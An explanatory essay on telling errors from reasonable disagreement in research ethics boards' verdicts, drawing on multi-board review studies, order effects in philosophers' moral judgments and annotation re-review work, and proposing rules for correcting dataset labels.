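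### Sorting the Australian disagreements

Warren and colleagues did not classify the differences they found as errors or reasonable disagreements. They did publish the invented application, though, so anyone can compare the boards' comments with it. The six main differences might be classified like this:

| Difference | Classification | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Several boards objected that nobody had destroyed the data after five years | Error: misreading the facts | The file, and any local rule on keeping data |
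| Many boards did not mention all the criteria for waiving consent | Unclassifiable | A recording of the meeting, or the board's own answer |
| Boards disagreed about whether the data were de-identified | Unclassifiable | A full list of the data, then a more exact definition |
| Boards disagreed about whether asking for consent again was practicable | Probably a disagreement: different thresholds | The response rate each board expects, and the rate it would accept |
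| One board said it does not approve sharing data outside the department | Unclassifiable | The source of this policy |
| Some boards commented on matters outside their remit | Error: misapplying a rule, if the verdict depended on it | The verdict the board would have given without the comment |

The objection about destroying the data is the clearest error. Neither the protocol nor the consent form promises to destroy the data after five years, and Warren and colleagues attribute the concern to the boards' own assumptions. A hurried reader could have combined the consent form's promise to destroy information about families whose babies are not born very preterm with the mention in the investigator's letter that over five years have passed. The investigator mentions this only to explain why contact details may be out of date. A board might instead have had a local rule in mind, in which case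 it did not misread the file. Warren and colleagues do not report these boards' verdicts, so nobody can use this finding to correct a label.

A coder also has to check which version of the file the board read. The two versions were supposed to be identical except for consent, but the trial's funding ends in 2008 in version A's letter, ten years before the trial, and in 2018 in version B's. If a version A board queried the date, a coder who looked it up in version B would wrongly record that the board misread the letter.

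The disagreement about de-identification begins with a gap in the application. The investigator assures boards in a letter that re-identification "will not be possible", but the protocol guarantees only the removal of names, addresses and contact details. The original trial also recorded when and where each baby was born, and the application lacks a full list of the data to be shared. If the dates of birth stay in, someone who knows the hospital and a baby's birthday could often pick out that baby's record. If 250 babies were born at an even rate over a year, with no twins, about half would have a birth date that no other baby in the trial shared.

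A board that simply accepted the investigator's word was therefore too trusting, but the board that saw "a clear risk" of identification also did not know exactly which data would be included. A full list of the data might reduce the disagreement between these boards. They would still have to decide how small the risk must be before data count as de-identified, and careful boards could set that threshold differently.

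The boards had more information about whether the researchers could ask for consent again. The investigator gave the number of participants in a letter and explained that the funding had ended. One board's record includes the view that the researchers could not possibly go back to the participants, while another's includes the view that "it is feasible to contact all participants". A third board accepted that contact might be possible but expected few replies. The boards may have guessed different response rates, which the researchers could check by contacting twenty families. They seem more likely to differ over how much effort makes seeking consent again impracticable, but their records don't show which explanation is right.

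The board that opposed sharing wrote, "We don't approve groups looking at data outside of department". If the board was applying the National Statement, it probably made an error, because the Statement lists criteria under which a board may waive consent. If the hospital has its own policy against releasing data, the board may have been following a local rule. Or the board's members may value privacy so highly that they would never consider the criteria met.

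The same board thought a waiver might contradict the original consent form, where participants read that their involvement would end after the last phone call. This inference looks faulty, because if that statement was a promise to leave people alone, asking them for consent again would break it more clearly than a waiver would.

Comments outside the remit included questions about authorship and about how other research groups were authorizing waivers. Warren and colleagues judged these comments against the requirements of the National Statement, but the boards themselves were unsure where their job ended. One asked where peer review stops and ethics review begins. *An analysis of decision letters by research ethics committees* (Angell, Bryman and colleagues, 2011) examined how British boards handle scientific issues, because some people had proposed limiting boards to ethical ones. A coder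 who accepts that proposal will count many more comments as outside the remit than one who does not.

Some boards also criticized the original trial, which another board had supposedly approved years earlier. One version A board said it had "no idea how much informed consent there was", because the birth of a very preterm baby is stressful. It rejected the application, even though its record also includes the views that the new study was related to the old one and that asking for consent again was impossible. Doubts about the original consent could explain the rejection, and they seem relevant if the new study relies on that consent. But the remark about consent refers to a point made by "MEMBER B", so these may be the views of different members. A coder who treats every comment as the board's reason could mistake disagreement among members for confusion.

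We can't infer from this exercise how common any of these reasons are among Australian boards. Fewer than 10% of the boards Warren and colleagues invited returned a review, and several of those that withdrew blamed their workload, so the busiest boards may be missing. All the boards knew that the application was invented and that researchers would compare their reviews. Warren and colleagues suspect that some boards treated the exercise as a test of how many problems they could find.

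A board's reasons are especially hard to interpret when they don't mention a criterion. The board may have overlooked it, or its members may have agreed about it quickly. Twelve boards had to consider a waiver, for which the National Statement lists nine criteria, but only three of the nine were among the 11 common themes. One board said the criteria had not been met but didn't say which ones. Some boards returned full transcripts of their meetings, while others returned a single paragraph.

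### The English consistency score

Warren and colleagues modelled their exercise on Shared Ethical Debate, in which England's Health Research Authority sends the same real application to many boards and compares their minutes. Trace and Kolstoe analysed two of these exercises. In exercise 19, boards reviewed the Chinese herbal medicine trial, and some disagreed about the word "storage". In exercise 20, they reviewed a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborns who sleep beside their parents.

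| | Exercise 19 | Exercise 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Boards | 15 | 20 |
| Provisional opinions | 9 | 15 |
| Unfavourable opinions | 6 | 5 |
| Separate comments | 315 | 530 |
| Themes | 130 | 87 |
| Common themes | 8 | 14 |
| Mean consistency score | 0.23 | 0.35 |

The consistency score is the share of a board's themes that are common ones:

score = common themes the board raised / all themes the board raised

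Trace and Kolstoe define a common theme as one that more than half the boards raised, although exactly half the boards raised four of the 14 common themes in exercise 20. Scores range from 0, for a board that raised no common themes, to 1, for a board that raised only common themes. The mean score in exercise 19 was 0.23, so on average more than three-quarters of a board's themes were ones that most other boards did not mention. Trace and Kolstoe think the contentious subject of exercise 19 probably explains its lower scores, so they advise comparing boards within an exercise rather than between exercises.

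The scores measure how scattered the boards' concerns were, but they are a poor guide to which boards did well. The highest-scoring board in exercise 19 raised nine themes, of which four were common, so it scored 0.44. The two lowest-scoring boards each raised 35 themes, of which five were common, so they scored 0.14. They raised more of the common themes than the highest-scoring board did, but the 30 other themes lowered their scores. Many of those 30 may have been trivial, since 37 of the exercise's 130 themes were about the participant information sheet, but one could have been a danger that every other board missed.

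Suppose a board reviews the protocol that would give patients over 90 kilograms too much of a toxic drug. It scores 0.50 if it raises four common themes and four others, but 0.44 if it is also the only board to notice the overdose. Mistakes can also increase scores. If six of ten boards misread the same page, their misreading becomes a common theme and all six score higher. Trace and Kolstoe suggest that an outlying board might need training or mentoring, but somebody should first check its unusual comments against the file.

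The score also depends on how finely the coder divides the themes. If the coder merged ten of a low-scoring board's thirty uncommon themes into one about wording, the board's score would rise from 0.14 to 0.19 with no change in its minutes.

Trace and Kolstoe counted a theme whether the board's comment on it was favourable, neutral or critical. In exercise 20, some boards considered the inclusion of vulnerable young mothers a problem, while others considered it a necessary part of the research. These boards raised the same theme, so they were scored as consistent, although they disagreed about something that led some boards to reject the study. A coder looking for reasonable disagreement would start with this kind of comment, because the boards seem to have known the same fact and weighed it differently.

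The English exercises share some of the weaknesses of the Australian one. The boards knew they were taking part, and Trace and Kolstoe noticed that some raised many themes while others said surprisingly little. The boards also could not question the researchers. In exercise 19, two-thirds of the boards commented on side effects or worsening infections, which the researchers had tried to address in their documents. A short conversation could have shown which boards had missed those passages and which had read them and wanted more.

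The Health Research Authority later changed the exercises to poll individual members, which can uncover a split that a board's minutes conceal.

### When is an omission an error?

Most of the errors so far have been in what boards wrote, but a board can also err by overlooking something. Angell and colleagues, who also studied boards' verdicts, compared the ethical issues in 54 letters in *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007). Three boards had each written one letter about each of 18 applications. Informed consent came up most often, followed by scientific design, the care and protection of participants, confidentiality, recruitment and documentation. Community considerations came up least.

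The three boards differed in the problems they identified and the remedies they recommended. A researcher who codes letters should record problems and remedies separately. If one board notices a risk of fainting and another doesn't, the second may have overlooked it. If both notice it, but one asks for a nurse to attend and the other for a warning on the consent form, they agree about the problem and may differ only about how much protection is enough. Angell and colleagues caution against treating inconsistency as proof of incompetence or caprice. They suggest that some principles are more firmly established in boards' routines than others, which could explain why consent gets so much attention.

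A letter is weak evidence of an omission because boards seldom write to researchers about what satisfied them. Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*, had better evidence because they recorded the meetings themselves. They recorded 20 board meetings at ten leading American medical centers between 2006 and 2009, and studied the reviews of 104 protocols. The Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with human participants, contains criteria that boards must apply. For each protocol, Lidz and colleagues identified the relevant criteria that the application had not adequately addressed, then checked whether anyone at the meeting mentioned them.

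| Criterion | Reviews in which it needed discussion | Reviews in which nobody mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of participants | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Comparison of risks and benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring of data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Minimizing risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protection of vulnerable participants | 55 | 7 (13%) |

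By contrast, the boards discussed informed consent in 102 of the 104 reviews, and asked questions about it or requested related changes in 92. Consent matters, but a badly worded form is also much easier to criticize than an unfair choice of participants, because judging that choice may require the board to think about people who aren't mentioned in the application. In an interview for Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz said boards often take a study's benefits for granted, though he also praised the discussions as thoughtful and serious.

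These percentages depend on what Lidz and colleagues considered adequate. They found that only 13 of the 104 applications compared risks and benefits well enough to need no discussion. A more lenient coder would have accepted more applications and might have found fewer omissions. They also counted a criterion as discussed if somebody raised it and the board moved on without an answer, which happened with risk minimization in two reviews.

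An omission is an error if the rules required the board to consider something relevant, nobody had already dealt with it, and the board failed to consider it. Rosenfeld points out that a lack of discussion may simply mean that a proposal is straightforward. For example, a board doesn't need to discuss the physical risks of a questionnaire about breakfast. Lidz and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only criteria that the applications had left open. Staff may also have dealt with a criterion before the meeting. Lidz told Relias Media that this is acceptable for some criteria if the board has a policy on it and the chair checks the work. A member may also have thought about fair selection while reading the protocol at home and seen no reason to bring it up. A recording is better evidence than minutes, but it doesn't show what members considered without mentioning it.

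Even a clear omission may not make the label wrong. For example, a board might approve a risky trial without asking why it recruits only at a homeless shelter. If the trial tests a treatment for an infection that spreads mainly in shelters, the researchers have a good reason to recruit there and the approval can stand. If they chose the shelter because its residents need the money, the board should probably have rejected the trial or asked for changes.

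Omissions matter more for approvals than for rejections. A study must meet all the criteria, so a board that finds one serious failure can reject it without considering the rest. To approve a study, a board must be satisfied about every criterion, so a single omission leaves the approval without full support. Several boards can easily overlook the same criterion. If three boards each overlooked fair selection 60% of the time, independently of each other, all three would overlook it in about 22% of the studies in which it mattered. Their approvals would look like agreement, and their letters would contain no mistaken reason for a coder to find. Somebody would have to ask the boards about fair selection and see whether their verdicts changed.

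## Asking reviewers to look again

When a board's letters leave its reasons unclear, a researcher can resubmit the same studies without saying so, ask the members whether they still accept what they wrote, or give them new facts and arguments and see whether they change their minds.

### The same 18 studies twice

Board 3 rejected 18 of the 60 studies that Boards 1 and 2 approved. Suppose it receives all 60 again some months later, with new titles and mixed in with other work. What it does next depends on why it rejected the 18:

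| Why Board 3 rejected the 18 studies | Rejected again, out of 18 | Newly rejected, out of the other 42 |
|---|---|---|
| It wrongly rejects 30% of approvable studies at random | About 5 | About 13 |
| It insists on prior consent | 18 | 0 |
| It wrongly believes that the law forbids delayed consent | 18 | 0 |

A board that makes random mistakes, such as skipping a page, would repeat all 18 rejections in a blind second review less than once in a billion attempts, so a full repeat rules out that kind of carelessness. But it can't distinguish a principle from a stable error, such as a mistaken belief about the law, because the members will still hold that belief months later.

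Results in between are harder to interpret. Suppose Board 3 rejects nine of the 18 again. It may have the same standards as the other boards but find half of the 60 studies confusing, and wrongly reject 55% of the confusing ones and 5% of the rest. Or it may object on principle to six studies and wrongly reject 22% of the other 54. Either way, it would reject about 18 studies the first time and about nine of those again. If the board reviewed all 60 studies five times, it would reject only one or two of them all five times in the first case, and about six in the second. But at six studies a meeting, even one repeat of all 60 would fill ten monthly meetings.

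Reviewing only the 18 rejected studies again would take three meetings, but the researcher would miss the approvals that a careless board would reverse. The members might also notice that they keep getting studies with delayed consent.

A board can change its verdict without having been careless. If nine members favour a study and nine oppose it, the outcome may depend on which members attend. The board may also have changed its standard for a good reason between the two reviews. In either case, the researcher learns that the board's view was not settled, but still doesn't know which verdict to keep.

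### Philosophers and the order of cases

Reviewers may also contradict themselves without misreading anything. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order of hypothetical cases affects the moral judgments of professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Some cases were versions of the trolley problem. In one, a bystander flips a switch to divert a runaway vehicle onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In another, he pushes someone into its path to save the five.

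The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011), a summary of the results, reports that 54% of philosophers judged the two trolley cases equivalent in one order and 73% in the other. For those with a PhD in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%. Pairs of cases about moral luck (a drunk driver who hits a tree or a girl) and about acts and omissions (snatching a drowning person's life vest or failing to offer one) gave similar results.

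In 2015 they published a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and one other case from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In the other case, the person who saves the five either pushes the victim or drops him through a trapdoor. On average, people rated flipping the switch 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, so the rating went from slightly good to slightly bad.

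| Who gave both cases the same rating? | Switch case first | Switch case second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants who saw the push case | 24% | 45% |
| All participants who saw the trapdoor case | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors who specialize in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The shift looks larger for the ethics specialists, but there were only 99 of them, and the difference between them and the other philosophers was not statistically significant.

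Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to reduce the order effect. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. It also affected philosophers who said they had expertise on the problem or already had a stable opinion about it.

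Wording had a larger effect than order. Participants chose between two responses to a disaster that would otherwise kill hundreds of people. In one version, the first response would certainly save 200 of 800 people, while the second had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. When the options were worded in terms of how many people would be saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 79% when the same options were worded in terms of how many would die.

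Nobody in these experiments judged the same case twice, but we can still estimate the minimum share of people who would have changed their answers. The groups were assigned at random, so each would have answered much like the other if it had seen the other wording. At least 47% of the philosophers (79% minus 32%) would therefore have changed their choice, give or take some sampling error. By the same reasoning, at least 21% of those who saw the push case would have answered the equivalence question differently in the other order.

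It is less clear that these people made mistakes. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man in front of a boxcar may notice a reason to object to the switch as well. But if that is a good reason, people who rated the switch case first rated it too soon. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that the effects might have a rational explanation. In a reply to two published critiques, Schwitzgebel (2015) still concludes that if the order of the cases sways experts' judgments so easily, those judgments may not be stable enough to support philosophical theories.

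One of the 2012 findings did not replicate in 2015. In the earlier study, the order of the cases also affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which treats harming someone as a means as worse than harming them as a side effect. Endorsement was 62% in one order and 46% in the other, compared with 59% and 62% in 2015. A reviewer's general principles may therefore be steadier than her verdicts on particular cases, though other details of the cases did change which principles people endorsed.

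Boards review several studies in one meeting, so a study with delayed consent might look worse after one with an excellent consent process. A researcher who repeats the review in the same order could mistake this order effect for a stable standard. Changing the order could make the effect look like carelessness, so she would need to try several orders. The effect might be smaller for boards, which have forty minutes and other members to consult, than for these participants, most of whom spent less than two minutes on a case.

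### Explaining a label, then judging the explanation

A researcher can also show reviewers their earlier judgments. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave four annotators 500 short texts, each with a statement, and asked whether the statement follows from the text, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators could choose more than one label and explained each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, they read everyone's explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

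Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who chose it still accepts their own explanation. In one item, the text says that a newspaper preprint might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement says that preprints can cost as much as $5:

| Label | Explanation, in short | Does its author still accept it? | Other annotators who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
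| Follows | A piece of newspaper costs $5 | No | 0 of 3 |
| Neither | The text says how low the price may be, not how high | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Neither | The text doesn't give a maximum | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradicts | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | No | 2 of 3 |

Both "follows" and "contradicts" count as errors here. The annotator who chose "contradicts" gave up that label even though two colleagues found the explanation sensible. This was probably the right decision, because the text does not rule out a higher price. But under this definition, a sound label would also count as an error if its annotator gave it up because the other explanations looked more convincing.

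When the annotators reviewed their 1,933 explanations, they accepted 1,712 (89%). They had given the 500 items 878 different labels in total, and 129 of these (15%) were errors. Without the errors, the average item still had 1.5 labels, so many items had more than one answer that somebody would defend. This was partly by design, because all the items came from a collection that earlier annotators had disagreed on.

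Annotators often judged their own explanations more leniently than their colleagues did. They stood by 92 explanations for "neither" that most of the other annotators rejected. Some may have been stubborn, and others may have had a defensible reading their colleagues didn't share.

Boards could review their old letters in the same way. In three of its 18 letters, Board 3 said that the researchers never ask for consent. If the members reread these beside letters in which Boards 1 and 2 discuss the consent plan, they would probably look for the page that describes it and withdraw the claim. The five letters that misstate the law would be harder to correct, because members who still believe that the law forbids delayed consent will accept the same explanation again. A board might also reject its explanation but keep its verdict. The members who called the consent arrangements "unsatisfactory"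 may agree that this was too vague and give a better reason for rejecting the study.

### Can a program find the errors?

Asking every reviewer to return is expensive, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether automated methods could find the errors instead. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. A ranking with all the errors at the top would have an average precision of 100.

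| Method | Average precision | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| Datamaps: labels that a small language model finds hard to learn | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4's ratings of the explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| The other annotators' judgments of the explanations | 46.5 | 47 |

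The four trained annotators' votes were more useful than those of 100 crowd workers, and their judgments of each other's explanations were more useful still. The comparison between GPT-4 and Datamaps is not quite fair, because only GPT-4 saw the explanations. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so its score is weak evidence about current models. The best ranking, with an average precision of 50.4, used the four annotators' votes and broke ties with Datamaps.

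Even so, 53 of the 100 labels ranked most suspicious using the annotators' judgments were not errors. Nearly all of these false alarms, and nearly all of GPT-4's, came from items with more than one valid label. These methods therefore tended to mistake disagreement that a researcher would want to keep for error. An ethics researcher could use such a ranking to decide which boards to contact first, but not to delete labels automatically.

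### A truth for each reviewer

Chew and colleagues reanalysed these labels in April 2026, using a model in which each reviewer can have a different right answer. With i for the reviewer, j for the case and t for the occasion, the model is:

Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Y is the label that the reviewer gives, and the formula means that its probability depends on five things:

| Term | Meaning | Example from an ethics board |
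|---|---|---|
| μⱼ | The interpretation of the case that reviewers share | The study is acceptable |
| δᵢⱼ | This reviewer's stable departure from it | The board objects to delayed consent |
| βⱼ | The difficulty or ambiguity of the case for everyone | The protocol is confusing |
| ρᵢ | This reviewer's habits across all cases | The board is severe |
| σᵢⱼₜ | Temporary influences on this occasion | The members are tired |

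Together, μ and δ make up the reviewer's own truth about the case. A board that changes its verdict because it is tired has made an error by its own standard, but a board that always objects to delayed consent has not. However, a board that consistently misreads the law also departs consistently from the shared interpretation, so δ would include its mistake along with the principled objections.

Chew and colleagues fitted separate models rather than estimating all five terms at once. In these models, they first counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, and then if the annotator later rejected the explanation for it.

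| | Compared with the consensus | Compared with the annotator's own later view |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between items | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation between annotators | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Odds ratio for ambiguous items | 9.05 | 0.68 |

The standard deviations are in log-odds. On the consensus measure, an item one standard deviation harder than average has about twice the odds of an error, while an annotator one standard deviation worse than average has only 1.35 times the odds. On the self-review measure, the item hardly matters. The typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own explanations, compared with about 21% for an annotator one standard deviation more self-critical and about 2% for one a standard deviation less self-critical.

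For a typical annotator, ambiguity raises the chance of disagreeing with the consensus from about 6% to 35%, but lowers the chance of rejecting their own explanation from about 8% to 6%. Chew and colleagues suggest that the annotators found their decisions on ambiguous items coherent even when other people disagreed. They conclude that a separate truth for each annotator describes this dataset better than a single truth.

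Part of the contrast follows from the definitions. If two annotators choose one label and two choose another, two of them must be wrong under any single consensus label, but all four may be right on the self-review measure. Items that divide people therefore always contain errors on the consensus measure, so the item would matter more there even if nobody had a distinctive point of view.

The measure of ambiguity is partly circular too, because Chew and colleagues derived it from the annotators' own labels. Items that count as ambiguous because people labelled them differently will contain more departures from the consensus. An independent measure, such as ratings reviewers give before seeing each other's verdicts, would allow a better test.

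The differences between annotators are also hard to interpret because there were only four annotators. One unusually modest person could account for much of the 1.19. A low rate of self-rejection may mean that someone works carefully or that they rarely admit mistakes. The model can't distinguish between these explanations, or between a careless first judgment and a careless review of a good one.

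In a third model, Chew and colleagues estimated the chance that one annotator would accept another's explanation. Annotators differed far more in how strictly they judged explanations (a standard deviation of 1.08) than in how acceptable their own explanations were (0.13). The typical annotator accepted about 91% of explanations, one who was a standard deviation stricter accepted about 76%, and one who was a standard deviation more lenient accepted about 97%. A board would find many more "errors" in its old letters if its strictest member checked them than if its most lenient member did.

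The model's evidence that some annotators are like-minded (a standard deviation of 0.48 between pairs) comes from only 16 author-judge pairs. The same four annotators wrote and judged the explanations, so in four of these pairs the author and judge are the same person. People may well favour their own explanations, which could account for part of the apparent agreement. This is another reason to heed Chew and colleagues' warning that such patterns do not prove there are several legitimate truths.

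### Twelve boards and one consent process

Unlike the annotators in these studies, the boards that reviewed the trial of blood transfusion practices in preterm infants had to answer objections. In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent the same protocol to twelve boards and replied to their concerns with standard responses, so that every board received the same information. The trial would compare stopping milk feeds during a transfusion with continuing them, two practices already in wide use. Parents would receive an information sheet, and their baby would enter the trial unless they objected.

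The published accounts of the first round differ. Trace and Kolstoe counted one outright approval, though they also wrote that three boards approved the trial immediately. Gale and colleagues, who ran the exercise, reported none. By their count, one board rejected the trial outright and eleven asked for a written response, after which nine of them approved it and two rejected it. On that count, 55 of the 66 possible pairs of boards (83%) gave the same opinion at first, rather than 45, so agreement fell even more steeply to the final 39 pairs.

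Ten boards objected to a sentence in the information sheet, according to Gale and colleagues' board-by-board record. The sentence suggested that babies outside the trial might face more risk than babies in it, and some boards considered this coercive. All nine boards that received a written response accepted a new version, which said only that taking part "may confer non-specific benefits". Two of the nine still rejected the trial because of the consent process.

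The researchers had removed the sentence, as most of these boards had asked, so the boards that went on to approve the trial were approving a different information sheet. Their approval doesn't show that discussion resolved the disagreement. Nobody showed that their objection was mistaken, and nobody had to change their mind about the original wording. A dataset that paired the boards' final verdicts with the original sheet would contain wrong labels, even though no board had made an error.

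The argument about opt-out consent is better evidence of how boards respond to reasons, because the researchers defended it and refused to remove it. Eight boards raised something about it:

| The board's first response | What happened |
|---|---|
| Staff must write down how they obtained consent and what the parents chose | Approved |
| Parents should have an opt-out form to keep | Approved |
| Staff should record that parents did not opt out | Approved with a note in the electronic record |
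| The researchers should justify opt-out consent further | Approved with a card for parents that explains the process |
| Opt-out consent seems unethical because it subtly pushes parents to take part | Approved after seeing more data |
| Parents must sign something, and an opt-out process would suggest that there is no risk | Rejected |
| Parents can be asked for consent, so they should be | Rejected |
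| This is recruitment without consent | Rejected without a written exchange |

The first three boards wanted better records, not a different kind of consent, so counting them as opponents of opt-out consent would exaggerate the moral disagreement. The board that initially called opt-out consent unethical changed its mind most clearly. Gale and colleagues report that it accepted the process, but they don't report why. The researchers' data may have answered its worry about pressure on parents, or its members may have decided that the argument wasn't worth continuing.

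Only two of the three boards that rejected the trial had received a written defence of opt-out consent. The third had discussed the trial with a researcher by telephone, so it had some chance to hear the other side, but we don't know how it would have responded to the written defence. It also argued that signed forms would protect researchers from legal action, which is a different reason from protecting parents' right to choose.

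One of the objections rests partly on the factual claim that an opt-out process makes parents think a trial has no risk. Researchers can investigate this by asking parents, but no survey could refute the view that researchers should ask for consent whenever they can, although it might affect how much weight someone gives that view.

*Parent and practitioner experiences of opt-out consent in neonatal intensive care* (Mitchell, Andrzejewska and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence from another trial with preterm babies, which compared routinely measuring their stomach contents with not doing so. Parents and staff generally supported opt-out consent because they considered the trial low-risk. Of the 85 parents who completed a questionnaire, seven had opted out and 70 said that staff had approached them at a convenient time. But only 18 had noticed the posters and banners, and some mothers first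 heard about the trial during labour or within hours of giving birth, when they felt unable to think about it.

Both sides could use these findings. Supporters of opt-out consent can point to the parents' approval. The board that feared parents would assume there was no risk might ask whether the opt-out process helped make the trial look safe. It might also ask what a mother's silence means if she was in labour when she heard about the trial. Mitchell and colleagues say the ethics of opt-out consent are still debated, and cite the split between British boards as evidence.

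None of the twelve verdicts counted as formal approval, which the researchers needed from only one board. *The WHEAT pilot trial* later used opt-out consent. Labels taken from official approvals would include a single "approve" and omit the three boards' rejections of the same consent process.

### Stubbornness and deference

Two boards kept their objection to opt-out consent after a written defence, and one gave it up. Reviewers can persist because they are stubborn or give way because they are tired or outnumbered, so these outcomes don't establish that the first two boards held a reasonable moral view or that the third had made a mistake. Gale and colleagues' written responses had a median length of three pages, but one ran to 13, and a board of volunteers might concede a point to avoid reading another response that long.

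How much we can learn from a change of mind depends on how common these reactions are. Suppose that half of a group of dissenting verdicts are mistaken and half are principled, and that a researcher gives every reviewer the relevant facts and the best opposing argument:

| | Reviewers mostly follow the reasons | Stubbornness and deference are common |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken reviewers who change their verdict | 80% | 50% |
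| Principled reviewers who change their verdict | 10% | 40% |
| Unchanged verdicts that are principled | 82% | 55% |
| Changed verdicts that were mistaken | 89% | 56% |

Looking again separates the two groups fairly well in the first column, but does little better than chance in the second. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for ethics boards, and they probably vary with who delivers the correction. Reviewers may be more resistant when a junior researcher points out page 14 than when the chair of a national committee does.

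Researchers can at least separate the effect of reasons from that of social pressure by giving reviewers a missing fact before telling them how anyone else voted, and by collecting each member's answer privately before the board discusses the case. If a reviewer changes her verdict after reading the missing fact, that fact is probably the cause, but if she changes it only after learning that eleven boards disagree with her, she may be deferring to them.

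A reviewer who changes her mind can explain why, and the researcher can ask her again a month later, away from her colleagues. If she has gone back to her old view, the discussion probably did not persuade her. A reviewer who keeps her original view can try to state the opposing case in terms its supporters would accept. If she describes delayed consent as "never asking the patient", she has not understood the plan. If she can describe the plan accurately and say which features she objects to, her persistence is much better evidence of a considered view.

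Board 3's five letters about the law would be a good place to try this. A lawyer could send the board the text that permits delayed consent in emergencies, without mentioning Boards 1 and 2. If the board then approves the five studies, its rejections depended on a mistake about the law. If it still says the law forbids them, it is persisting in an error. If it accepts the lawyer's correction but rejects the studies because nobody should enter an experiment before agreeing to it, the researcher should check whether the board has applied that principle to other studies. Nine of its other letters, written before anyone corrected it, apply the same principle.

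## Which labels to correct, which to keep, and how to score a model against them

If Board 3 still rejects the five emergency studies on principle after the lawyer's correction, the researcher has a better reason to keep its labels. Checks on other boards may reveal a mistake that changes the verdict, or may be inconclusive. Dataset builders need a rule for each outcome, preferably written before the checking starts so that nobody can adjust it to get the verdict they prefer.

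### Correcting a label

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Record each board's verdict along with the reasons for it, the board's confidence, the rules it applied and the version of the protocol it read.
2. Check every verdict for errors, including approvals and verdicts that most boards share.
3. If a verdict rests on an error, show the board the evidence and ask whether it wants to keep, change or withdraw the verdict.
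4. Keep the verdicts that survive as a label distribution, even if only one board holds a particular view.
5. Mark the verdicts that nobody could resolve, and publish results with and without them.

A verdict applies only to the version the board read, so a coder should pair the final approvals of the transfusion trial with its revised information sheet. The coder should also check each verdict against the rules in force when the board gave it.

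Confidence can help the researcher decide which boards to contact first, but it is no reason to give a board's verdict more weight.

In the third step, the researcher should send the board only the evidence, not the other boards' votes. The researcher should keep the original verdict in the dataset beside the revised one. If the board never replies, the researcher can leave its verdict out of the label distribution but keep it in the record, so that later users can disagree with the exclusion.

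### Approvals need checking too

A researcher with little time will probably check the dissenting verdicts first, because a lone rejection looks more like a mistake than a tenth approval does. Suppose 100 boards review a study, 60 approve it and 40 reject it, and a quarter of each group misread the protocol. If the researcher checks every verdict and drops the mistaken ones, 45 approvals and 30 rejections remain, so the approval share is still 60%. If she checks only the rejections, 60 approvals and 30 rejections remain, and the share rises to 67%.

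The minority in this example was no more careless than the majority. It lost ten verdicts because someone checked its verdicts for errors and didn't check the majority's. Where most boards reject a study, checking only the minority raises the rejection share, so this practice makes boards look more united on every study they disagree about. A model that sides with the majority then scores better than it deserves.

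Dissenters may make more mistakes than the majority, and under Dawid and Skene's assumptions they usually do. A researcher can test this by checking verdicts from both sides, since checking only the dissenters' verdicts assumes the answer. If she cannot check every verdict, she could check a random sample from each side.

Even if the researcher checks rejections and approvals with equal effort, she may find more of the mistaken rejections, because a rejection letter has to give reasons and an approval may give none. Suppose she finds 80% of the mistaken rejections but only 20% of the mistaken approvals. She drops eight rejections and three approvals, and the approval share becomes 57 out of 89, or 64%. To find the other mistaken approvals, she would have to ask the approving boards specific questions, such as how patients in the study can refuse to take part.

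### Twelve boards review the drip study

Suppose twelve boards review the drip study, and the researcher checks all their verdicts:

| Boards | Verdict | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Approve | No error |
| 2 | Reject | They missed the consent plan on page 14 |
| 2 | Reject | They hold that nobody should enter an experiment before agreeing to it |
| 1 | Reject | Its letter calls the consent plan "unsatisfactory", and it has not answered questions |

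The raw approval share is 7 out of 12, or 0.58. Excluding the two boards that missed page 14 raises it to 7 out of 10, or 0.70, and also excluding the unresolved board raises it to 7 out of 9, or 0.78. If the two boards instead read page 14 and then approve, the share is 9 out of 12, or 0.75.

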